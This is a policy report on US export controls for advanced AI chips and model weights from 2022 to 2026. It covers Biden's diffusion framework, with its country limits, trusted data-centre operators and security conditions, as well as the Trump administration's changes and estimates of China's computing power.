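Whether a company needed a licence depended on where it was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. A German company could buy chips for a data centre in Germany without a licence, but a Polish company building one there could not. Buyers from partner countries also had to promise not to rent chips to companies from outside the group for training the largest closed models.

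The new requirement applied to data-centre chips above the upper limits of the 2023 rule. Gaming cards were exempt outside the embargoed countries, even if they exceeded those limits. Companies could also send chips to private firms in the middle group for assembly, development or storage, provided the finished products did not go to embargoed countries.

### Converting the limits into chips

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), so that a buyer could not get more computing power by choosing faster chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit for a country in the middle group was:

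790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = about 49,900 H100s

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per owner per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| One country with a security agreement | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| One national operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
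| The same operator, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| The same operator, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Each country's limit was a single total for three years. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its limit and then refuse them. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted towards the limit.

CSIS warned that the country limit would shrink as chips improved, from about 50,000 H100s to 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 13,200 GB300s. The number of chips falls mostly because each newer chip is more powerful. The limit would shrink only relative to American companies' clusters, which would grow while it stayed fixed for three years.

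The GB300 exposes a flaw in the TPP measure. Its TPP is based on its very fast 4-bit arithmetic, which is useful mainly for running trained models. A country that used its whole allowance on GB300s would have had roughly a third less computing power at 8 bits than one that used it all on H100s.

### Trusted data-centre operators

Companies that wanted more chips could apply to BIS to become one of two types of "validated end user", which could receive large quantities without a licence for each shipment.

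Universal operators had to be headquartered in a partner country. With a single approval, a company such as Microsoft or Google could build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed countries, subject to three limits on where it put its computing power:

- no more than 25 per cent outside the partner countries
- no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the group
- for American companies, no more than 50 per cent outside the United States.

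A company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore put up to 70,000 in Malaysia and up to 250,000 across the whole middle group. An American company of that size had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

National operators could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but needed a separate approval for each country they built in. BIS set their quarterly limits about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models, so a national operator could grow quickly but would always have less computing power than the leaders.

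Chips bought by either kind of operator did not count towards the host country's limit. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company first buys chips under ordinary licences, and those chips count towards the country's limit. Once the company becomes a national operator, it gets its own allowance, and its new chips no longer count towards the country's limit.

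### Security in exchange for chips

Trusted operators had to protect their buildings, computers and staff to a standard that few commercial data centres outside the large cloud companies would already have met. The basic requirement was FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security level for cloud services that handle unclassified data, with a check by an outside assessor every year. BIS added conditions of its own:

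- **Buildings:** no windows in the server area, and either guards patrolling at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
- **Staff:** no unescorted access for anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services. Former employees of Chinese companies needed extra vetting.
- **Suppliers:** no reliance on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based in China.
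- **Records:** a count of chips at each site twice a year, and a report within 30 days if any went missing in transit.

National operators also had to be able to show that chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how quickly the chips answered a signal from a secure server nearby. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than two milliseconds, the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server.

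Another condition made it harder to steal model weights over a network. The operator had to restrict any outgoing connection fast enough to copy the whole model within six months to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it in six months requires only about 63 kilobytes per second, so the condition would have covered almost any useful connection.

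The framework also restricted some rentals of AI chips, which the unfinished 2024 cloud proposal would only have monitored. A trusted operator could not train a closed model using more than 10²⁶ operations for a company headquartered outside the partner countries. But such a company, ByteDance for example, could still have rented the operator's chips to run finished models or to train smaller ones, such as one on the scale of DeepSeek's V3.

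### Malaysia's routes to more chips

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wanted 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025. It had several options under the framework:

1. **Small orders.** It could buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these would not count towards Malaysia's limit. It had to buy directly from the exporter instead of a distributor, and certify that it had not exceeded the annual total.
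2. **Ordinary licences.** BIS would normally approve these, but all Malaysian buyers without trusted status shared the country's 49,900 H100s. The company would have needed a firm purchase order before it applied.
3. **A government agreement.** Malaysia could double its limit to about 99,800 by promising to protect the chips. According to Defense One (2025), this meant bringing its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security into line with American ones.
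4. **National operator status.** This would allow the company 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027, if it met the security conditions and gave up its Chinese equipment.
5. **An American tenant.** The company could lease its building to a universal operator, which would bring its own chips, up to 7 per cent of its worldwide total.

Only the fourth route would have given the company control of all 100,000 chips, but it was slow and uncertain because four federal departments had to approve the application. CSIS thought that data-centre owners with loans to repay would probably lease to American cloud companies instead of waiting.

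The ordinary country limit was small compared with Malaysia's plans. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network equipment, so the limit of 49,900 H100s would have used roughly 70 megawatts. Nearly half of the 3,500 megawatts planned for 2027 was for the best Nvidia chips, and the limit would have covered only about 4 per cent of that half.

### The first control on model weights

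A thief who copies a model's weights gets its abilities without training it, and can remove its safeguards more easily than an ordinary user can. BIS therefore required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, the same threshold that Biden's 2023 order set for reporting. It applied a presumption of denial for companies based outside the partner countries.

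Companies from partner countries could store such weights without a licence in their own data centres in middle-group countries if the sites met the main security conditions. OpenAI could therefore keep its weights in a secure Microsoft data centre in Brazil, but could not give them to a Brazilian bank. The bank could still use the model over the internet, because BIS placed no new limits on that.

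The control also applied to models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips under American jurisdiction. Nearly every cluster large enough to reach 10²⁶ operations used such chips, so BIS could cover most closed models of that size outside China.

BIS anticipated that developers might evade the threshold by training a large model and using it to write the training data for a smaller one. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. For example, a small model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations on data from a closed model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ would have a total of at least 1.4 × 10²⁶ and need a licence.

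#### Published weights and the rising threshold

BIS exempted any model whose weights the developer had published. It argued that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones, that small companies and safety researchers depended on open models, and that "for now" their benefits outweighed their risks. It knew of no open model that had been trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Users could train an open model further without making it subject to the control, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the original amount, whichever was higher.

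Open models would also raise the threshold for closed ones. BIS would use the most efficient published methods and common benchmarks to estimate how many operations a developer needed to match the best open model. Closed models trained with fewer operations would be exempt. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, that figure would replace 10²⁶. The reasoning was that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was available for free.

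The legal text did not quite achieve this. Suppose a developer publishes both an efficient training method and an open model that it trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model matches closed ones trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Matching the open model now takes at most 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the existing threshold, so the threshold doesn't change. The closed models still need a licence, although an equally good model is free to download. The mechanism failed if open models caught up by using computing more efficiently, as DeepSeek was doing, rather than by using more of it.

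CSIS pointed out that the exemption also gave developers in the middle group a reason to publish their models. But these developers would probably have had to rent chips to train at that scale, and a cloud company could not be sure beforehand that a customer would keep a promise to publish. The company might have refused the work to avoid breaking the rule.

### Allies in the middle group

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the partner list, and the others, including Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states, were in the middle group. On the day of the announcement, the European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some member states and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division was awkward for a single market in which companies expect to move goods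 freely between member states.

Other groupings were harder to explain. *Computational Resource Control*, a paper from India's Manohar Parrikar Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses (MP-IDSA), noted that Singapore, a trusted American partner, was in the same group as Yemen. The country limit also did not vary with a country's size, so India and Malta were each allowed 49,900 H100s.

CSIS suspected that the administration had grouped countries by an unofficial test of whether their governments could and would enforce export controls as strictly as the United States. That would be a reasonable test, because a loyal ally with weak customs checks can still be a good route for smugglers. BIS's published criteria were similar, but the rule did not explain how any country had scored on them. A middle-group government could get a higher limit by giving assurances, but BIS set out no requirements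 or procedure for a country such as Poland to join the first group.

The limits would have had a large effect on only a few countries. Most countries in the group had no plans for close to 50,000 H100s, and buyers in the Middle East and Central Asia gained from the exception for small orders. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) objected that a whole country was limited to a fraction of the computing power of one leading American company. That is true of the country limit alone, but a country with two national operators could have had about 690,000 H100s by 2027, plus any that American companies installed there.

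The political objection was stronger. BIS openly intended to keep the middle group of countries from reaching the most advanced AI. CSIS argued that telling countries they were unlikely to win is very different from telling them "you are not allowed to try". It expected richer countries to look for ways to depend less on American technology, even if they accepted the limits for the time being.

### Nvidia and Oracle

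Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president for government affairs, attacked the rule as more than 200 pages of regulation drafted in secret. He argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without improving security and would control technology already found in gaming computers. The last claim was largely wrong, because BIS had exempted gaming graphics cards except those going to embargoed countries.

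His complaint about complexity was fairer. CSIS counted 19 requirements for trusted operators, and the rule contradicted itself in places. The allowance for retraining open models was 2 × 10²⁵ operations in the introduction but 2.5 × 10²⁵ in the legal text. One passage required an agreement between the two governments for national operator status, while another said only that officials might seek one. BIS expected only 800 additional filings, but a company would have needed a lot of legal advice to find out whether it had to file.

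Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7 per cent limit. If Oracle spent half of the money on H100s at about $25,000 each, it would buy 130,000 of them and would need almost 1.9 million worldwide to stay within the limit. A percentage limit favours the largest cloud companies because they can put more chips in a country before reaching it. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive vice-president, published several attacks on the rule and warned that it would give Chinese companies much of the world market.

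According to CSIS, more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States, and more than three-quarters was in the partner countries. The limits would have roughly preserved this distribution. They mainly threatened companies that had planned to grow fastest in the middle group, so Oracle's difficulty does not show that the shares were unreasonable for the industry as a whole.

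### Would customers turn to China?

John Villasenor, writing for Brookings, made a broader version of Glueck's argument. He expected the limits to give other countries a reason to find or develop alternatives to American chips. The strength of this objection depends on what Chinese companies could offer.

In early 2025, Huawei's Ascend 910B performed 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's newest chips. Of 263 AI models whose hardware was known, only two had used Ascend chips, according to an Epoch AI count cited by CSIS. The consultancy SemiAnalysis projected that Huawei would have 1.8 million 910B and 910C processors made by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million faster ones in the United States alone.

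If Huawei had exported a tenth of its projected output, or 180,000 chips, and each had been as fast as a 910B, they would have matched between 51,000 and 73,000 H100s in 16-bit calculations. That is roughly the limit for one middle-group country. The 910C is faster, so the figure might have been higher. But Chinese developers were already short of chips, and every export would have left them with fewer.

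This is good evidence that China could not have replaced American supplies in 2025. It is weaker evidence about 2027, when the first limits were due to end, because Huawei would have had time to increase production and foreign buyers would have had a reason to help it. Chinese companies could also compete without exporting chips. CSIS thought countries that resented the American limits might build on free Chinese models, such as DeepSeek's, which run on whatever hardware a company already has.

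### The case for the framework

Heim (2025), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, considered whether export controls could create a global AI ecosystem led by the United States. Governments and companies wanted Nvidia's chips and had no comparable alternative, so Washington could ask them in return to secure the chips, report on them and give up Chinese equipment. The United States would have less to offer once a competitor appeared, which was a reason to make the trade early.

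CSIS also described a commercial benefit for American cloud companies. Middle-group customers would rely on them and, over time, find it expensive to move their data, software and staff to another supplier. The critics saw the same dependence as a reason for countries to leave American suppliers. Countries could plausibly have stayed or left, depending on how soon a good alternative became available.

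Anthropic supported the framework in an April 2025 submission to the Commerce Department, but asked for more enforcement funding and an easier way for middle-group countries with secure data centres to get more chips. It also thought the limit on small orders was too high and that smugglers would exploit it.

The arithmetic supports Anthropic's position on small orders. Thirty front companies with separate owners could together have bought about 51,000 H100s a year without a licence, more than the country limit for all three years. Exporters had to notify BIS in advance of shipments equivalent to about 200 H100s or more, so officials would have known about many of the sales. But they would still have had to identify which buyers were genuine, and they had failed to do that with the front companies that bought Xeons a decade earlier. The country limits and security conditions would have made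 large-scale diversion harder, but smugglers could still have exploited the small-order exception through front companies, a method they already knew.

### A rule for the next president

Critics also objected that an outgoing administration should not reorganise the world chip trade in its last week. BIS had worked on the policy for about a year but, as export control law allowed, had not published a draft for comment. According to news reports cited in Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), officials had consulted Trump's team.

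The timetable partly addressed the objection. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, or with the strictest security conditions until January 2026, and BIS invited comments in the meantime. Trump therefore had almost four months to change the rule before it affected most sales. But foreign governments and data-centre owners had to plan during those months without knowing whether the limits would last. CSIS thought Trump would probably keep and expand the framework. Instead, two days before the May deadline, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

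## January 2025 to December 2026: what the Trump administration dropped, kept and rebuilt

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Over the next two years his officials abandoned the diffusion framework, kept the older chip rules and agreed to let China buy better chips for a fee. In 2026 they brought back several ideas they had dropped, mostly in forms that gave officials more discretion.

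| Biden measure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2023 executive order, including reports on the largest models | Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, and it still tests models |
| Chip limits of 2022 and 2023 | In force, but BIS now judges some sales to China case by case |
| Memory and equipment controls of December 2024 | In force |
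| Foundry rule of January 2025 | In force, and stricter since November 2026 |
| Diffusion framework of January 2025 | BIS declined to enforce it from May 2025 and repealed most of it in November 2026 |

### The 2023 order and the safety institute

Trump cancelled Biden's order in a document titled "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Regular reporting on the largest models had not begun, so nobody learned whether the reports would have been useful.

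The AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but much of its work continued. In July 2026, it and its British counterpart published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, an open Chinese model (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*). The Congressional Research Service sees a wider shift in federal policy, away from aligning AI with human values and towards protecting against threats such as cyberattacks.

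### Eighteen months to repeal a rule

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the diffusion framework and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the framework "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies (quoted in Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*, 2026). Officials also thought it would damage relations with other countries.

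But BIS did not formally repeal anything for 18 months. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether a press release could suspend a regulation. GAO found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May 2026, that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the framework was still legally in effect. The government has five years to bring a case, so exporters had to decide whether to rely on its promise not to enforce the framework.

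BIS never enforced the framework, so the withdrawal is poor evidence of how well it would have worked. The department's reasons for withdrawing it were predictions, as were the arguments of the framework's defenders.

In early 2026 Trump officials circulated a draft replacement for the Biden rule that again set requirements by quantity, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. Orders of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would get quick approval. Larger buyers would need permission to apply for a licence and would have to accept American inspectors. Anyone planning 200,000 or more chips in one country would have to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States, and their government would have to give security assurances.

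The draft's lower limit was about twice Biden's allowance for small orders, measured by TPP, but Biden had required no licence below his and had not asked buyers for investment. When reporters compared the two schemes, the Commerce Department called Biden's "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*. The department withdrew the draft in March. The draft suggests that officials accepted licensing by quantity but wanted more from buyers in return.

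### What stayed in force

The 2023 rule still required licences to export the best chips to about 40 countries, and to companies anywhere in the world with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Trump administration kept these controls despite its hostility to Biden's AI policy, which is fair evidence that both parties accepted the controls' purpose, though it does not show that they worked.

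The administration was less consistent about named companies. In September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder for a listed company to avoid them by setting up a new subsidiary. In November it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The change was due to return on 10 November 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025). By July 2026 BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008, according to CSIS figures cited by S&P Global (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Yet BIS was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301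 million.

### The H20, for 15 per cent

Biden left office without restricting Nvidia's H20, a chip weak at training models but good at running them. In April 2025, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, campaigned against the decision. In May he called the controls a failure, arguing that they had pushed Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers and led Beijing to invest "aggressively" in its own supply chain, as Trend's *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu* reports. The administration gave way in July, and in August the White House announced that Nvidia would get licences in return for 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

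Then, in September, China's internet regulator ordered companies including ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Liberal.gr's *Χουάνγκ (CEO Nvidia) για την απαγόρευση από την Κίνα*. By November the White House was blocking sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and Beijing was barring large companies from buying a weaker Nvidia chip. Huang said he had no plans to ship anything to China, according to Space Daily's *Nvidia shares fall as CEO dashes hopes for China chip sales* (2025).

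### The H200, for 25 per cent

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, if the American government received 25 per cent. BIS turned this into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule did not change the 2023 limits, so the H200 still needed a licence. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

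The H200's TPP is 15,832, more than three times the limit of 4,800 and almost seven times the H20's. AMD's MI325X scores 20,919, just under the new limit, while Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000. As in 2022, BIS apparently set the limit with particular products in mind. It also added a criterion for memory speed, which the 2023 rule lacked.

The rule also set conditions for each sale, as described in Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) and Mondaq's *总部在哪里，管制跟到哪里*:

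- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Exports of a product to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American users.
- The seller had to certify that American customers had enough supply and would not lose factory capacity.
- The chips could not go to military or other forbidden users, and the applicant had to identify certain remote users.

Trump collected the money through a 25 per cent tariff on imported advanced chips meant for customers abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips going to the American laboratory for testing have to pass through customs. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and ECRA forbids charging for a licence application, which may explain why he used an import tariff.

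The administration presented case-by-case review as a way to weigh the risk of each sale without a sweeping ban. Members of Congress from both parties remained worried about selling advanced chips to China. The payment is the weakest part of the policy, because a fee does not reduce a chip's military usefulness. The volume cap has a clearer security purpose, since it limits how much computing power China gains relative to the United States.

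Khan had argued in 2021 for selling chips to China to keep it dependent on them. But dependence gives Washington leverage only if Chinese companies keep buying, and by late 2025 their government was telling them not to. The episode is a poor test of Biden's 2022 decision to block the chips, because Beijing might have acted differently if Chinese companies had never lost access to them.

Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. Yet customers headquartered in China accounted for $7.9 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to 26 July 2026, about 8 per cent of the total, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Both figures can be right if many of those customers were buying for data centres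 outside China.

### Chinese-owned companies abroad

On 31 May 2026, BIS published guidance stating that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needed a licence for advanced chips wherever it was located. This had been the law since November 2023. National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) explains that in January 2025 BIS moved the requirement for some chips into a part of the regulations that the diffusion framework rewrote. When BIS stopped enforcing the framework, some exporters may have thought the older requirement had lapsed too.

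Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the gap a "HUGE problem" and thought Chinese companies had very likely used it to buy Blackwell chips at scale. An unnamed industry source put the number in the hundreds of thousands, according to NewsX's *Why US Suddenly Blocked Nvidia AI Chips From Reaching Chinese Firms Worldwide* (2026). Trump officials disputed that there had been any gap, Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) notes. Beijing criticised the guidance, although lawyers saw it as a clarification, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*

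The officials had the better legal argument. Their own H200 rule, issued in January, had excluded Chinese-owned companies abroad from the relaxed review, which would have made no sense if those companies needed no licence. But a requirement can still fail in practice if exporters believe it is suspended, and BIS left them in doubt for a year. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had. The episode supports Biden's decision to apply controls based on where a buyer is headquartered. It also shows the drawback of folding a working control into a much larger and more contested rule.

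### Licences for rented computing power

Biden's unfinished cloud proposal would have required identity checks and reports. On 19 November 2026 BIS went further and required licences for advanced chips going to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That threshold equals 758 H100s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and is less than half of what the diffusion framework had let one small buyer import each year.

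Sellers must now find out who rents computing power from their customers, and who owns those renters. If a data centre's operator refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use. The requirement also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content are exempt if the exporter reports them, which might help companies such as ByteDance.

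A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each month. The rule sets no quotas, unlike Biden's framework, which had given each of the five countries a fixed limit.

Unlike the 2024 proposal, the new rule covers foreign companies that rent out their own Nvidia chips, but it leaves out data centres inside the United States. The threshold also allows useful work. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed for earlier estimates, 758 H100s could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's in about four months, but would need more than ten years to reach Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

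#### Doubts about timing and legal authority

The rule appeared days after Huang resigned from Nvidia amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that the Commerce Department had investigated for possible chip smuggling. The Justice Department had not concluded whether the former executive was a spy (The Korea Times, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom*, 2026). *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have hastened the rule, but a 132-page regulation must have been in preparation for much longer.

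The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The law firm WilmerHale took this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured looser chip sales to China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

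BIS presented the rule as an extension of existing controls. It argued that since 2023 exporters had needed a licence if a Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it invited companies that had broken this requirement to report themselves. This argument is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that providing computing capacity "would not be subject to" the regulations. BIS had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it the power to control remote access. BIS has a stronger legal basis for attaching conditions to new chip exports than for regulating the rental of computing power.

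The same rule repealed most of the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights. BIS kept both the exception for sending chips abroad for manufacturing and the framework's worldwide extension of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### Voluntary tests before release

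Trump again addressed the most capable AI models in June 2026, after new ones became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, he told agencies to set up a framework by 1 August under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Trump held that draft back on 21 May, reportedly because he feared it would hinder American companies competing with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

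Biden had required companies to report on any model trained with more than a published amount of computing power. Trump's order made participation voluntary and ruled out its use to create a licensing system. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. This could cover efficiently trained models that a computing threshold would miss. But outsiders cannot check the test, and it does not cover biological weapons, which had been central to Biden's reports.

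Officials also learn more from access to a model than from a company's account of its own tests, but the company has to agree to give them access. The Congressional Research Service warned that there would be gaps if major developers declined. It also warned that a government store of details about models and their flaws would attract hackers, as critics had said of the reports required under Biden.

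### Eighteen days of licences for Mythos and Fable

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, Lutnick imposed a compulsory control on one developer, Anthropic. It covered the company's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. In a letter, Lutnick required Anthropic to get an "individually-validated license" before sending either model to any country or giving any foreign person access, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

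The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check users' nationality at short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos. He lifted it for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

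In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick listed these terms in a letter quoted in the Hindustan Times article *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

#### The disputed danger

Lutnick's first letter gave no details of the threat. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards from a company that CNN identified as Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but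 through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, citing the renamed safety institute. He said that such letters, unlike licence applications, did not need review by other departments. Because the government published no evaluation, nobody outside the government could judge whether the risk justified the shutdown.

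#### A wider control than Biden's

Biden's control on model weights had let foreigners use closed models over the internet, but Lutnick's control covered such use in every country and applied to a single developer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented and notes that three earlier BIS opinions had treated remote use of software as outside export control. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the control.

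Section 4.2 of Biden's order did not let officials delay a dangerous model's release. Lutnick found that an export control could delay a release in practice, because a company that cannot separate foreigners from Americans has to cut off both. The method was crude, and Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. They expect those countries to seek alternatives they can control. CSIS had made a similar prediction about Biden's limits on the middle group.

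### Published limits and private letters

| Subject | Biden version | Trump version |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned companies abroad | Mandatory general rule from 2023 | The same rule, restated in 2026 |
| Rented chips | Proposed identity checks, with reports on training above 10²⁶ operations | Mandatory licences above 12 million TPP, judged case by case |
| Testing dangerous models | Mandatory reports of test results above 10²⁶ operations | Voluntary access, with coverage decided by a classified test |
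| Foreign access to models | General rule for closed weights above 10²⁶ operations | A private letter to one company, lifted after 18 days |

Kessler's testimony suggests that developers had less choice about joining the voluntary system than the order implied. He told the House committee that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the new process. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected to "the government picking the customers".

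Officials can act quickly by letter and adapt each demand to a new danger, which Biden's fixed thresholds did not allow. But companies cannot plan around a limit they have not seen, and a government can use private demands to favour one competitor over another. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that major policy was increasingly made this way instead of through rules that applied to everyone. Under Biden, BIS had also sent private letters, to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, but it published a general rule within weeks. After the Anthropic letter, BIS had issued no general rule on access to models by the time it repealed its rule on model weights.

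Only Congress can settle the legal doubts permanently. The Remote Access Security Act had some support from both parties but had not become law by late November 2026. On models, the Congressional Research Service listed the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a bill that would require evaluations before certain systems are deployed. It also listed a discussion draft that included security tests for the most advanced models.

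## 2022 to 2026: how far the chip rules limited China's computing power and AI

By late 2026 researchers could measure some effects of the chip rules fairly well and others hardly at all. They knew roughly how many AI chips Chinese companies had bought lawfully, because Nvidia and AMD publish their sales. Their estimates of how many chips Chinese companies had made, smuggled in or rented abroad were less precise, and so were their estimates of China's total computing power. They could also compare Chinese models with American ones, but the size of the gap varied widely between tests. Very little was public about the effect on China's armed forces, even though BIS had given military use as a main reason for the rules.

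The controls can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another. A country that is short of chips can still train a good model if its engineers use them efficiently, and an army may need only a tiny part of the national supply.

Most of the estimates below are in H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes as a chip's top speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. An A100 counts as about 0.32 and an H20 as 0.15. The unit does not account for memory, so it is better for comparing how chips train models than how they run finished ones.

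### Lawful purchases

The fullest count appeared in spring 2026 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies largely on Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Number bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | March to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
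| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 35,500 | 22,000 |

The total is about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000.

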